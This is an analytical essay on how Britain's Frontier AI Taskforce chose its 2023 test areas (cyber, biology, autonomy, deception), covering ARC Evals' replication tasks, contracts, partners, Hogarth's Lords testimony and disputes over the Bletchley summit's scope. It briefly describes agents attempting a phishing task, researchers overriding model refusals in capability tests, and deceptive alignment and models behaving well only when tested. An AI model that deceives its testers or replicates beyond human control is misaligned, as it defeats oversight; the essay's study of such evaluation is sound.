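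The tasks ranged from trivial to very hard. One of the easiest was to retrieve a simple piece of text. Harder tasks included counting the dogs in a picture, and finding two people who had joined a certain company in the past six months and working out their email addresses. One technical task was to modify an existing language model so that it could handle longer texts. Another was to carry out a complete phishing attack on a student volunteer, like the one AISI later described. The agent had to design a fake login page for the attack and put it online.

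Kinniment and colleagues built four simple agents by connecting GPT-4 and Claude to scaffolding, a program that ran the model in a loop. The program gave the model its task and a record of what had happened so far. The model replied with some reasoning and a command, such as an instruction to a server or a click in a text-only web browser. The program carried out the command, added the result to the record and prompted the model for the next command.

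No human could help once a run had begun, which was a stricter rule than in the earlier tests. If a model refused to continue, however, the researchers overrode the refusal, because they were testing what the models could do rather than what they were inclined to do. They supervised the riskier tasks and did not let the agents email outsiders or put a fake website online.

People then graded each run on a three-point scale, with full completion at the top. Each of the four agents tried all 12 tasks, and nine of the 48 runs, or 19 per cent, ended in full completion. All nine were on four of the easiest tasks. The agents made some progress on the other eight tasks but completed none of them.

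The GPT-4 that OpenAI released completed three more of the 12 tasks than the early version, a large difference on so few tasks. OpenAI had trained the later version further to make it more helpful and less harmful, without intending to make it better at replicating itself. A test on an early version can therefore miss abilities that the public will get, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on early access to models, as the Taskforce was about to.

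The low scores may have understated what the agents could do, because each agent had only one attempt at each task and might have succeeded on another. Soon after the report came out, a reader got ChatGPT to write a working program for counting the dogs. He used no scaffolding and helped only by pasting in the error messages. He argued that the important question was whether any agent could do the task with a reasonable number of tries and some help. The researchers agreed that better agents were almost certainly possible, and they had seen agents solve the dog task at other times. But they maintained that solving parts of a task with a person at hand is different from completing it alone.

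The strict test is the right way to assess the danger from a model that has escaped human control, because nobody would be there to paste in its error messages, but it understates the danger of misuse.

The 12 tasks also supplied a rough threshold. Kinniment and colleagues reasoned that an agent would have to manage almost all of them before it could replicate and adapt in the wild, so an agent that failed most of them probably could not yet do so. Passing them all would not prove that an agent could, because it might still fail outside the tests. The researchers also warned that the result was a poor guide to the next generation of models, and that further training of existing models could produce much more competent agents.

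The surviving version of the report dates from December 2023, but *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey from October, had already summarised it. The survey also described a second test that a government team could use, WebArena, in which agents carried out tasks on working copies of four common types of website. The best agent based on GPT-4 completed 10.59 per cent of the tasks. The survey described the evaluation of models as agents as "in its infancy".

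### How well each risk could be tested

To be useful to a minister, a test needs a set of tasks, a scoring rule, and a threshold at which the score becomes concerning. Shevlane and colleagues wanted results to inform decisions such as whether to delay a model's training or release, which is hard without a threshold. The table below compares the areas the Taskforce emphasised with three that it gave less attention or could hardly test.

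| Risk | Tasks by mid-2023 | Scoring rule | Threshold for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Questioning by experts; repeatable tests that Anthropic kept private | Mostly expert judgement | None published |
| Cyber-attack | Probing of GPT-4 by experts | Mostly expert judgement | None published |
| Autonomy | The 12 tasks of Kinniment and colleagues | Human grading on a three-point scale | A rough one: completing almost all the tasks |
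| Bias | Established public benchmarks | Numerical scores | No agreed level |
| Persuasion | Google DeepMind's word game; probing of GPT-4 by experts | Clear for the game, judgement for the rest | None published |
| Deception and harmful disposition | Questions about, for example, shutdown | Easy to count, but weak evidence of behaviour | None |

Ease of measurement alone does not explain the Taskforce's choice. If the Taskforce had simply wanted numbers by the autumn, it would have started with bias and left biology until later. Researchers had been measuring gender and racial bias in language models for years and had standard benchmarks that any team could run. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* found that both the early and the released version still reinforced stereotypes, and that some versions hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. OpenAI also had automated tests that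 estimated how often a model produced hate speech or forbidden advice on self-harm or crime. No public test for biological weapons was as exact.

Ease of measurement is a better explanation if it applies only to choices among risks that were already on the list for their severity. Autonomy and deception both belong to loss of control. Tasks, a grading method and an organisation that could run them already existed for autonomy. Deception was harder to test because there was no agreed way to distinguish a well-behaved model from one that behaved well because it was being tested. It makes sense that a new team would start with autonomy and treat it as a partial substitute for the other loss-of-control risks.

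If severity and ease of measurement were the only criteria, persuasion would have had a strong claim to equal treatment. In Google DeepMind's game "Make-me-say", a model had to lead an unsuspecting human partner into saying a particular word, so the scoring was clear. The game was simple, and success at it wouldn't show that a model could change an election. But OpenAI's GPT-4 system card also cited studies in which political appeals written by the older GPT-3 were nearly as effective as those written by people, and OpenAI's red-teamers thought GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor. This was at least as much evidence as anyone had published on biology.

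Persuasion may have ranked lower because ministers saw it as less deadly. They may also have worried that testing machines for their power to change voters' minds would invite suspicion about the government's motives. Both explanations are guesses, and the early tests don't show which is right.

It is also hard to treat the available tests as a separate cause, because they existed only because somebody had already decided that these dangers deserved the effort. OpenAI chose the fields for its red team partly from risks that researchers had observed in earlier systems and partly from the uses that interested its customers. It admitted that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". ARC Evals studied replication because its staff feared that models would seize power. A government team that took over the existing tests would also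 have taken over these judgements, whether or not it meant to. Testing what it could would therefore have largely meant following the concerns of the AI companies and the researchers around them.

Britain already employed experts in biological weapons and computer security to protect the state, which gave biology and cyber a further advantage that the table leaves out. No finished test existed for either, but red-teaming depends more on experts than on benchmarks. Anthropic made a similar point about the expertise inside national security communities, which it wanted to use to describe how an attack might happen. Building reliable tests was still difficult for everybody that autumn, as Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* acknowledged. A team with only a few months to produce something could hire a biosecurity specialist much sooner than it could develop a measure of deception.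 This fits what AISI wrote in 2024 about needing expertise in-house or a partner who had it. It also makes the Taskforce's choice of first partners better evidence of its priorities than the state of the published tests.

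## September and October 2023: the Taskforce's first partners and test areas

The earliest Taskforce contract on the public record went to Trail of Bits, a New York cybersecurity firm. DSIT engaged the company on 24 July 2023, five weeks after the government named Hogarth as chair, to develop evaluations of AI models' cyber capabilities. The four-week contract was worth £164,700, according to a notice on Contracts Finder (2023), the government's website for public contracts. The Taskforce announced the partnership more than six weeks after the contract began, in its first progress report on 7 September.

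A contract takes time to arrange, so somebody had probably chosen cyber by mid-July. Hogarth would have had only a few weeks to weigh it against other risks, and officials may have begun the work before he arrived. In the notice, DSIT still described the Taskforce much as it had in April, as a body that would lay the foundations for the safe use of models across the economy and keep Britain at the forefront of the technology, and did not mention national security.

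### Contracts that ended with the summit

By September DSIT was treating the cyber work as a national security matter. On 14 September it signed a follow-up contract with Trail of Bits for work titled "Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security" in DSIT's *Framework Award Form*. The full title ends with "Phase 1B, Month 2-3", so the four weeks in July and August were probably the first month of a single project.

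According to a notice on Contracts Finder, the follow-up contract cost £406,100 and ran from 18 September to 30 October, two days before the summit opened. DSIT awarded it without a competition. On Find a Tender, the government's website for larger contracts, DSIT justified the award by citing the company's "unique capability" but did not say what that capability was.

DSIT used the same phrase about Faculty, a British company that builds AI systems for clients. Faculty's contract, worth £487,325, began on 5 September, two days before the progress report, and ended on 3 November, the day after the summit. The notice on Contracts Finder linked to the government's page about the summit. In a formal award notice, *AI Safety Research Services*, DSIT stated that only Faculty could supply the services, for technical reasons. Faculty had already worked for the government for nearly a decade, including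 on an early warning system for Covid in the NHS and on software that detected Islamic State propaganda online.

The government did not announce Faculty's role until October. IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023) reported that the company would work out how far language models could "uplift a novice bad actor's capability", and how future systems might increase that risk. The Taskforce was therefore paying for research on uplift, which nobody had yet properly measured. The announcement did not specify whether the novices would attempt a cyber-attack, a biological attack or something else. It also did not describe a method, so it is unclear whether Faculty compared people who had a model with people who had only web search.

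These direct awards are consistent with AISI's later statement that it chose areas where it had expertise or could find a partner that did. They are equally consistent with the Taskforce being in a hurry, since a department can make a direct award faster than it can run a competition, and both contracts ended within a few days of the summit.

### Eleven partners and the risks they worked on

The Frontier AI Taskforce named six outside organisations in its September report. It added three in October and two more in its second progress report on 30 October, when it put the total at 11. AISI later counted six new partnerships since September in a summary, but the published lists contain only five.

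The table gives the work that the Taskforce described for each partner. The last column marks where the risk has to be inferred.

| Partner | Announced | Work described | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | 7 September | Risks where cybersecurity and frontier AI meet | Cyber |
| ARC Evals | 7 September | Risks "just beyond the frontier", before the summit | Autonomy, inferred from its earlier tests |
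| RAND | 7 September | Role not stated | Biology, inferred from its own research |
| Redwood Research | 7 September | Role not stated | Perhaps loss of control, inferred from its field |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 7 September | Social evaluations of frontier models | Societal harms |
| Center for AI Safety | 7 September | Links with the wider scientific community | No single risk |
| Faculty | October | Uplift to novice bad actors | Misuse, field not stated |
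| Gryphon Scientific | October | Language models as a tool for rapid progress in the life sciences | Biology |
| Advai | October | Role not stated | Perhaps weak safeguards, inferred from its field |
| Apollo Research | 30 October | Loss of human control over AI systems | Loss of control |
| OpenMined | 30 October | Technical infrastructure for safety research | No single risk |

Advai looks for weaknesses in AI systems so that its clients can defend them. According to IT Security Guru, the three contracts announced in October concerned how AI could improve people's abilities in specialised fields, and the risks around current safeguards. Faculty's and Gryphon's contracts covered the first topic, so Advai's presumably covered the second.

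Four of the 11 organisations fit misuse, if RAND belongs with biology. Two or three fit loss of control, depending on what Redwood Research did, and one fits societal harms. The count for loss of control is close to that for misuse, which is surprising because the Taskforce mentioned cyber and biological threats at the start of its September report, but not loss of control. But the count gives equal weight to a company with half a million pounds of work and an organisation that the Taskforce was merely "engaging with", so it is a poor guide to how much effort went into each area.

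Autonomy came into the programme through ARC Evals. The September report states that ARC Evals had already evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems for autonomous replication and would now work closely with the Taskforce, but it gives no argument for testing autonomy. Its opening paragraph gives no indication that autonomy was one of the main test areas.

By the end of October the Taskforce was describing its partners' expertise more explicitly, as covering "biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour". "Deceptive behaviour" refers mainly to the work of Apollo Research, a safety organisation that studies how language models behave and how they work internally. Its subjects included deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reported that the Taskforce wanted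 Apollo's help to understand how people might lose control of AI.

The Taskforce's work with Apollo on deception suggests that it did not choose test areas simply because it could measure them, since deception was among the hardest risks to test. But the Taskforce took on deception late, after it had arranged the work on cyber and autonomy, so ease of testing may still have affected the order.

The Collective Intelligence Project was the only partner whose stated role was to work on societal harms. The non-profit works on ways to give the public a say in how new technology develops. Its two founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, joined the Taskforce on secondment to develop "social evaluations", a term the Taskforce did not define.

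### Biology, RAND's null result and the arrival of chemistry

On 7 September the Taskforce gave biological threats as a reason for its work, but none of the six partners it named that day had a stated biological role. Gryphon Scientific, an American consultancy with experience in public health and biodefence, began its contract two weeks later, on 21 September. Unless RAND was already covering the subject, the Taskforce had chosen biology as a test area before it had anyone outside government to do the testing. This suggests that it chose biology because of how much harm an attack could do, and looked for a tester afterwards.

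According to DSIT's notice on Contracts Finder, Gryphon was to identify the potential of language models "to drive rapid progress in the life sciences". The contract does not mention weapons. DSIT may have used legitimate biology as a stand-in for dangerous biology, since a model that greatly speeds up ordinary laboratory work might also speed up an attacker's. DSIT's 2024 notice *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* gives some support to this explanation, as it promised that all of AISI's biological evaluation research would be based on peaceful applications.

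Gryphon's contract was worth £52,776 and ran until 20 November, more than two weeks after the summit. The two Trail of Bits contracts together came to £570,800, nearly 11 times as much. These amounts are a poor measure of how much the Taskforce cared about biology relative to cyber. Expert advice on biology may have cost less than building cyber tests, part of Faculty's money may have gone on biology, and the government's own biological experts do not appear in contract notices. Biology also soon received more money, when AISI awarded Gryphon a new contract in December. AISI later extended that contract to 8 April 2024, which brought its value to £392,486.78 (Contracts Finder, 2024).

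RAND's role in the biological work is uncertain. The Frontier AI Taskforce mentioned the American research organisation in its paragraph on ARC Evals, alongside Redwood Research, and wrote only that it would engage with Jeff Alstott, Christopher Mouton and their team "in driving forward this agenda". From that passage alone, RAND would seem to belong with the work on autonomy. The link to biology is that Mouton's team was studying whether language models help people plan a biological attack. RAND published interim findings in October 2023 and the final results in January 2024.

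The study came much closer to measuring uplift than the classroom exercise at MIT had. RAND randomly assigned people to teams that planned an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and compared how workable their plans were. It found no statistically significant difference. This is evidence against a large effect from the models of summer 2023, at least on planning, but it is little help in judging whether a model could assist someone in the laboratory. The study compared teams, and each team produced only one plan, so there were few results to compare and the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

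The null result came too late to influence the choice of biology and did not reverse it. By January 2024 AISI had already awarded Gryphon its new contract, and in February chemical and biological capabilities were still one of AISI's two streams of misuse work. This is defensible, because the Taskforce had never claimed that existing models made a biological attack easier, only that a system which became more capable at modelling biology could do so. In October it added that it expected a handful of companies to finish training much more capable models in the first half of 2024. A finding about the models of 2023 could not settle whether to test their successors. The weakness of this argument is that a body that tests for a future danger can always answer a reassuring result by pointing to the next model.

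Chemistry became part of the published testing plan later, as the Taskforce turned into AISI. Neither progress report mentions chemical weapons, and Gryphon's contract covered only the life sciences. The government treated chemical and biological risks together in its October discussion paper, and when it launched AISI on 2 November, it listed chemical science among the subjects that the early evaluations would probably cover.

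Contract notices were slower to combine chemical and biological testing. Early in 2024 DSIT (2024) was still asking for "tool-enabled bio evals", biological tests in which the model could use other software. A separate notice from that year, for the chem-bio evaluations worth about £950,000, is the earliest to cover both subjects.

No official explained why chemistry was added to the plan. British security planners already grouped chemical and biological weapons with radiological and nuclear ones, and OpenAI's experts had questioned GPT-4 about all four. A team that had found a way to test a model's knowledge of biology could reuse much of the method for chemistry. Any of these would be enough to explain the addition without new evidence that chemical attacks had become more likely.

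### Ten researchers and seven advisers

The Taskforce needed partners because it had very few people. In June, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher on frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April. On 12 September, Hogarth told a House of Lords committee that he now had ten people "with real frontier expertise". He also said researchers could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

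In its reports, the Taskforce preferred to count its team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from three in June to more than 50 in September and 150 at the end of October, when the Taskforce wrote that it had tripled its research team's capacity. The number of staff can't be reliably worked out from these totals. Ten people with 50 years between them average five years each, and at that average 150 years would mean 30 people, but a few senior professors could account for much of the increase. AISI later reported that it took on another 23 researchers between October and February 2024.

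The Taskforce had about ten people in mid-September, too few to build tests for bias, disinformation, biology, hacking and autonomy all by 1 November. It therefore had to choose among these areas and rely on other people's methods.

The researchers' backgrounds help explain their choice of methods. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce, some of the early recruits came from Microsoft and DeepMind. Others came from the Center for Human-Compatible AI and two of the Taskforce's own partners, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, all of which try to keep advanced AI safe and under control. Yarin Gal, a machine learning professor at Oxford, was to join as research director. David Krueger of Cambridge, whose research group studied alignment, helped the Taskforce decide the scope of its research programme before the summit. Researchers with these backgrounds already knew the work of ARC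 Evals and thought loss of control was a serious problem, which is probably why autonomy became a main test area even though it was missing from the Taskforce's opening argument.

The advisory board had seven members in September. Three held senior posts in national security:

- Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.
- Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser responsible for intelligence, defence and security.
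- Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security.

Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were AI researchers. Bengio had signed the extinction statement in May, and Christiano had run OpenAI's work on language model alignment before co-founding the Alignment Research Center, the parent organisation of ARC Evals. The other two were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a general practitioner who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Matt Clifford, the vice chair, who was also preparing the summit for Sunak.

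The advisory board's membership shows that the Taskforce wanted both security officials and AI researchers involved. Hogarth believed that Keast-Butler, Collins, Bengio and Christiano had never sat on an advisory board together before. The membership also shows that by September the Taskforce's links with the security services, which the announcements from April to June had not mentioned, were official and public. It does not establish why the Taskforce chose its test areas, such as whether it tested cyber because of GCHQ, autonomy because of Christiano, or emphasised weapons because of the security officials.

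The board's membership does not prove that its members chose the test areas. The government announced the board on 7 September, after Trail of Bits had finished its first contract and Faculty had begun its own. The members may have given advice privately over the summer, but the Taskforce did not publish any. The board's membership also does little to explain the choice of biology, because none of the seven short biographies in the progress report mentions biological weapons or biosecurity, although Collins and van Someren may well have dealt with both. Christiano's link to ARC Evals might explain that partnership, or the Taskforce might have wanted ARC Evals anyway, since few other organisations had tested a model for autonomous replication.

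### The reasons Hogarth gave

Hogarth gave the fullest first-hand account of the choice from the period on 12 September, when the Communications and Digital Committee questioned him for its inquiry into large language models. Baroness Harding, a committee member, asked whether the Taskforce was concerned only with reducing risks. He replied that it was a matter of order: "We have chosen to prioritise the national security risks up front". Work on other areas would start in parallel, and the Taskforce would turn to the opportunities once it had begun to deal with the dangers.

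He gave several reasons for starting with national security. People "inside the frontier community" had begun to point to cybersecurity and biosecurity problems, and the Taskforce wanted to get ahead of them because delay could lead to large-scale harm. Some people were giving briefings about possibly serious increases in risk in certain areas of national security. The British state already employed experts who had spent their lives protecting the country from cyber and biological attacks, but the companies had been trying to work out the security implications of their models without contact with these experts. The Taskforce could connect the two groups.

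His remaining reasons were practical. He had learned from building start-ups that a team that tries to do everything at once tends to get nothing done. The summit was also seven weeks away, and he wanted something concrete to show there on safety "as it applies to national security".

This testimony complicates the case that the state's existing fears led the Taskforce to biology and cyber, because Hogarth credited people working on frontier AI with the specific warnings about both. He named no one, but Anthropic had been briefing governments on its biological findings that summer. The two explanations are compatible, since AI researchers may have supplied the warnings and an established security system may have made ministers and officials ready to act on them.

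Hogarth also said that Sunak had told him to quickly build a research team that could help the government work out the right "guardrails" for the technology. He did not list specific dangers. If his account is complete, Sunak left Hogarth and his officials considerable freedom to decide what to test first. But this is only Hogarth's summary, given in public about a programme he had to defend.

To illustrate the stakes, he cited WannaCry, a ransomware attack that had hit the NHS. He said it had caused £90 million in damage and shut down processes at more than 80 NHS trusts. The example supports his point that a cyber-attack can hurt ordinary people, but WannaCry did not involve a language model, and the example does not show how cyber risks compare with others. He did not tell the committee why biology and cyber should come before disinformation, or how the Taskforce had compared them.

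Donelan gave a different kind of reason, about who should do the testing, in her letter to the same committee on 2 November. She wrote that "only Governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security", because the tests need very sensitive knowledge and could get private companies into legal trouble. A new public body with a small staff might sensibly begin with the work that nobody else can do and leave bias to the universities.

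Donelan's claim was too strong. Anthropic had already spent six months testing its own model with biosecurity experts, and the Taskforce itself had hired private companies for its work on cyber and biology. It is more plausible that governments can do some of these tests better than a company can, because they hold secret information about real attackers and can share it with cleared staff. But her letter came at the end of the Taskforce's life, and it may describe a justification that ministers settled on after the choice rather than the thinking behind it.

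### What Hogarth's account leaves out

The choice of autonomy has no comparable explanation. When Hogarth set out his priorities for the Lords, his examples were hacking and biological attack, and a model that copies itself to other computers does not fit easily beside them. The most likely reasons are the recruits' backgrounds, Christiano's place on the board and the method that ARC Evals had ready, but this is inferred from who was there. The dates and names could look the same even if none of these people had argued for autonomy.

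The other witnesses that day would have chosen different priorities. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI), named three short-term risks from language models: mass disinformation, effects on the labour market and large-scale cyber-attacks. Only cyber-attacks were among the Taskforce's stated priorities.

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had chaired a group for DSIT that proposed ideas for the Taskforce. He told the Communications and Digital Committee that none of the ideas concerned defence, because it is hard to get such ideas from people who work in defence. One of the group's suggestions was to work closely with government call centres so that the Taskforce's staff could learn what problems people faced. Lawrence accepted that security was a current issue but wondered why the work was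 not in the Ministry of Defence, since a similar American task force was in the US Department of Defense.

Lawrence's evidence shows that DSIT had asked for ideas and received a set focused on priorities other than national security, so the national security focus must have come from another source. This may also explain why there are so few public records of the decision, since advice from people in defence and intelligence would rarely be published.

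Harding objected to the people Hogarth had chosen for the advisory board, who included no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She contrasted the board with the 1980s inquiry into fertility treatment, which was led by a philosopher, Mary Warnock. She had also spent much of that year on online safety, and asked how the Taskforce would deal with harm to vulnerable people in everyday life. Hogarth, 11 weeks into the job, asked for patience and said that more members would follow. He said Stokes-Lampard could represent a patient who arrives at the surgery with a diagnosis from ChatGPT. Harding accepted the answer but suggested that he reflect on the wider social questions.

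By the end of October the Taskforce had recruited Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's team on machine learning ethics and accountability and had helped run a large public red-teaming event in Las Vegas that summer. Part of her job was to develop evaluations of AI's effects on society. The Taskforce appointed her a few weeks after Harding's criticism, but it had already begun its work on society, having announced the secondment of Siddarth and Huang five days before the hearing.

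## The summit's scope and the dispute over what it left out

The UK government published the scope of the Bletchley summit on 25 September 2023, thirteen days after Hogarth told the Lords that the Taskforce was putting national security first. The government limited the summit mainly to misuse and loss of control, and left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other bodies. The Taskforce had never explained in its reports why some risks could wait. The summit's organisers did give a reason, but trade unions, campaigners, researchers and a House of Lords committee all thought the government's focus was too narrow.

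### What the summit would and would not discuss

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) already uses "frontier AI" in the same sense as ministers did in October. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, OpenAI coined the term in a white paper of 6 July. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI then adopted it for their new industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but counted only models that exceed the best existing ones, which would have excluded every model then on sale. The government's definition also covered models that match the best, so the summit could discuss a model like GPT-4.

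The government also included narrow AI systems, which are designed for a single task, if they had dangerous capabilities. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding model, is the kind of narrow system that might need checking. Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Committee that DeepMind had tried to assess the model's potential for dual use when releasing it. Rachel Coldicutt, who writes a newsletter about the internet, described a diagram from the scope paper that sorted AI into four boxes. Frontier models and dangerous narrow systems were in scope, while low-risk narrow systems and general-purpose models behind the frontier were out.

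The government's examples of misuse were biological and cyber-attacks, the development of dangerous technologies and interference with critical systems. It was much vaguer about loss of control, which it described as risks from advanced systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". It did not mention any behaviour that somebody could test for, such as a model copying itself or deceiving its testers.

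The government gave two different reasons for this selection. It wrote in the scope paper that these harms were among the few "most likely to be realised at the frontier". DSIT cited the severity of the risks and the pace of development, according to Tech Monitor. A harm can meet only one of these criteria. Bias can ruin someone's life but isn't specific to the newest models, and a new model could cause an unprecedented problem that does little damage. Severity is the better reason for urgency, but the scope paper contains no estimate of it beyond a remark that misuse could cause deaths.

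The government defined AI safety as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, including psychological and economic harms to individuals. That definition covers harms from bias, such as an unfair refusal of a loan, so the government needed a separate argument for leaving them out of the summit.

### The argument from existing processes

The government argued that misinformation, bias and mass automation were "best addressed by the existing international processes that are underway" and by each country's own arrangements. Abroad, it pointed to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, and at home to its March white paper and wider work across government. It said the summit would complement these efforts rather than duplicate them, and insisted that it was not minimising the risks left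 out.

This argument holds only if no existing forum addressed misuse and loss of control, an effective one already addressed the other risks, and covering every risk would have weakened a short meeting.

The case for a new forum was good. Michael Frank, a researcher at the American think tank CSIS, reported in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that British officials had defended it by saying that the existing forums mainly dealt with other aspects of AI or included only advanced economies. The summit brought in nine countries that belonged to none of the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership, among them China, Nigeria, Kenya and Indonesia. But the absence of these countries from the existing forums is also a reason not to leave societal harms to those forums. Kenya could now discuss AI-assisted weapons with the richest countries, while bias and automation were left largely to groups it had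 not joined. Kenya did have a seat at the UN, which the UK government (2023) had listed on 4 September among the bodies working on AI but did not list in the scope paper.

The claim that others were already dealing with societal harms was weakest within the UK. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle, objected that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes". Existing laws, such as those on data protection, did apply to AI and gave people some protection. But nearly seven months after the scope paper, the government was still building the system it had pointed to. Donelan (2024) told the Lords that the government had set aside £10 million to prepare regulators for AI, had not yet formally established a structure to coordinate them, and had promised to review gaps in their powers. The government's early findings suggested that existing law could make it hard to hold developers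 accountable for some of the risks their models created.

The summit lasted two days and had room for about 100 people, which limited what it could cover. The organisers still included some of the subjects they had left to others. Frank listed bias, lost jobs and disinformation under one of the four groups of risk that delegates discussed. In its closing statement as chair, the UK government recorded a "substantive discussion" of AI's wider effects on society, though it described misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as particularly pressing.

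The government's scope paper assigned one important subject, market power, neither to the summit nor explicitly to anyone else. In Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, Gina Neff, who ran a technology and democracy centre at Cambridge, warned that a few companies could come to dictate the terms of the economy. She said such questions were not up for discussion at the summit. Ben Brooks of Stability AI made a similar point about competition. He had a commercial interest in the subject, because his company released open models and competed with the firms at the frontier, but that doesn't invalidate his point.

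The division of labour therefore reasonably justified a new meeting about new dangers, but it gave much less assurance that anyone was already dealing with the older ones.

### Whether the summit shaped the tests

The Taskforce's test areas were close to the summit's scope. Both covered biological misuse, cyber misuse and loss of control. The Taskforce approached loss of control through autonomy, and later also through deception. In September, neither the Taskforce nor the summit's organisers named chemical weapons.

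The Taskforce's work did not match the summit's scope exactly. The scope included dangerous narrow systems and interference with critical systems, but none of the Taskforce's 11 partners had a stated role on either. The larger difference was that the Taskforce kept a strand of social evaluations. It had just taken on people to measure societal harms, which is odd if ministers thought other bodies were best placed to deal with them. Most likely, the division of labour was meant for the summit's diplomatic agenda and nobody applied it to the Taskforce. Test results could also have been useful to the regulators and international forums to which the government had left societal harms.

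The scope paper's publication cannot have caused the Frontier AI Taskforce to choose cyber and biology, because DSIT had already hired Trail of Bits in July, and on 7 September the Taskforce gave both threats as reasons for its work. The Taskforce may have influenced the summit instead, but publication dates don't show when officials made their decisions, and they had been planning the summit since at least June.

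The two projects also shared people, including Clifford and Donelan. In a September statement to Parliament that covered both, the UK government linked the Taskforce's new name to systems that "could pose significant risks to public safety and global security". Discussions among these people are at least as likely to have shaped both projects as either project is to have influenced the other, though no published document establishes that they did.

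Loss of control is the one area where the summit may have influenced the Taskforce. It was missing from the Taskforce's opening argument on 7 September, but by 25 September it was one of the summit's two main subjects. By 30 October, Hogarth listed deceptive behaviour among the fields his partners worked in. Pressure from the summit could explain this sequence, but so could a small team starting with easier tests and needing longer to arrange the hard ones.

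### The Ada Lovelace Institute on "frontier"

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, had objected to the term "frontier model" before the scope paper came out. In July its associate director Andrew Strait, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, called it an "undefinable moving-target term" that excluded existing models from regulation and attention.

Davies and Birtwistle (2023) developed the objection in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, written for the institute and dated 7 September. They pointed out that there was no agreed way to tell whether a model was at the frontier, and that some people in the industry claimed no model then in use qualified. They thought the frontier was a poor target for regulation because it keeps moving. They still welcomed public investment in understanding the most advanced systems, since the companies' own research was so opaque.

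The government's definition partly addresses Strait's criticism, because it covered models that match the current best. The government also wrote that it was working to identify where the frontier was. A moving boundary is a bigger problem for a law than for a testing team, because a company has to know whether a rule applies to its product, whereas the Taskforce only had to pick a few models to examine first.

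In the institute's other objection, which is harder to answer, Davies and Birtwistle wrote that AI's risks depend closely on where people use it and do not simply grow with its capabilities. A system far behind the frontier can do unexpected harm when somebody uses it in a new way without testing it or consulting those affected. Evaluations of frontier models would not detect this harm, because the system responsible might never be selected for testing. Even when a model is selected, laboratory testers can't know how every employer or public body will use it.

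They also argued that a broader definition of safety need not weaken work on extreme risks, since testing before release and greater accountability for developers would help with many dangers. This is convincing for legislation, because a single duty to test could cover both bias and biological weapons. It is less convincing for the tests themselves, because questions about pathogens don't measure how a model treats job applicants, and a team of ten researchers has to decide which test to build first.

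### The open letter from unions and campaigners

On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners called it a missed opportunity in an open letter to Sunak. Connected by Data, which campaigns for public influence over technology, organised the letter with Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation to which most British unions belong. Amnesty International, Mozilla and the largest American union federation also signed. Cantwell-Corn (2023) published extracts from the letter for Connected by Data in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*.

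The signatories complained that the agenda was "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems whose makers wanted to shape the rules. They pointed to harms people already suffered, such as losing a job because of an algorithm, being unfairly profiled for a loan, or being policed on the basis of discredited predictions. They also objected that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI.

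They were right that most of their examples were outside the summit's scope, but they described the agenda inaccurately. The scope paper does not use the word "existential", and the first danger it lists is misuse, including cyber-attacks, which were not a remote risk. Many of the systems they worried about were not frontier models, so the Taskforce's tests could have done little about those systems whichever risks it chose. The letter makes a stronger case for enforcing and extending the law than for changing the Taskforce's test areas.

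Kamala Harris, then US Vice President, challenged the ranking of risks more directly in a speech in London on the summit's first day. Frank quoted her example of an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm: "is that not existential for him?" This is a fair reply to anyone who treats present harms as trivial, but a government with limited staff must also compare how many people each danger could affect and how likely each one is. Neither Harris's example nor the scope paper includes that comparison.

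The UKTN guest article *The AI Safety Summit was a success* (2023) defended the summit's narrow focus by arguing that people should believe experts such as Altman and Hinton when they warn of danger. Such warnings are a good reason to investigate a risk, but they don't show that it should take priority over other risks.

The government does not appear to have directly answered the letter on attendance. Its best reply is in the scope paper, where it said a small meeting would allow a focused discussion. It also listed its efforts to consult more widely: a ministerial roundtable with civil society groups, four official events in October with bodies such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, and online question sessions with Clifford and Donelan. The October events came after the government had published the scope, so they could change what delegates heard about the chosen risks,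 but probably not the choice of risks.

Some of the critics attended the summit. On 1 November, a group of civil society attendees published a joint statement, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), acknowledging that they were only a small subset of the organisations working on AI. The group included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank concerned with extreme risks, so the dispute was not simply between people who feared catastrophe and people who didn't.

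The attendees disagreed with Hogarth about the order of work. They wrote that enforcing existing law and giving regulators new powers was the groundwork for handling later risks, because a society without institutions to deal with current problems would be unprepared for future ones. If the government had been willing to legislate, it could have pursued both at once, because regulators would do most of the enforcement and AI researchers most of the testing.

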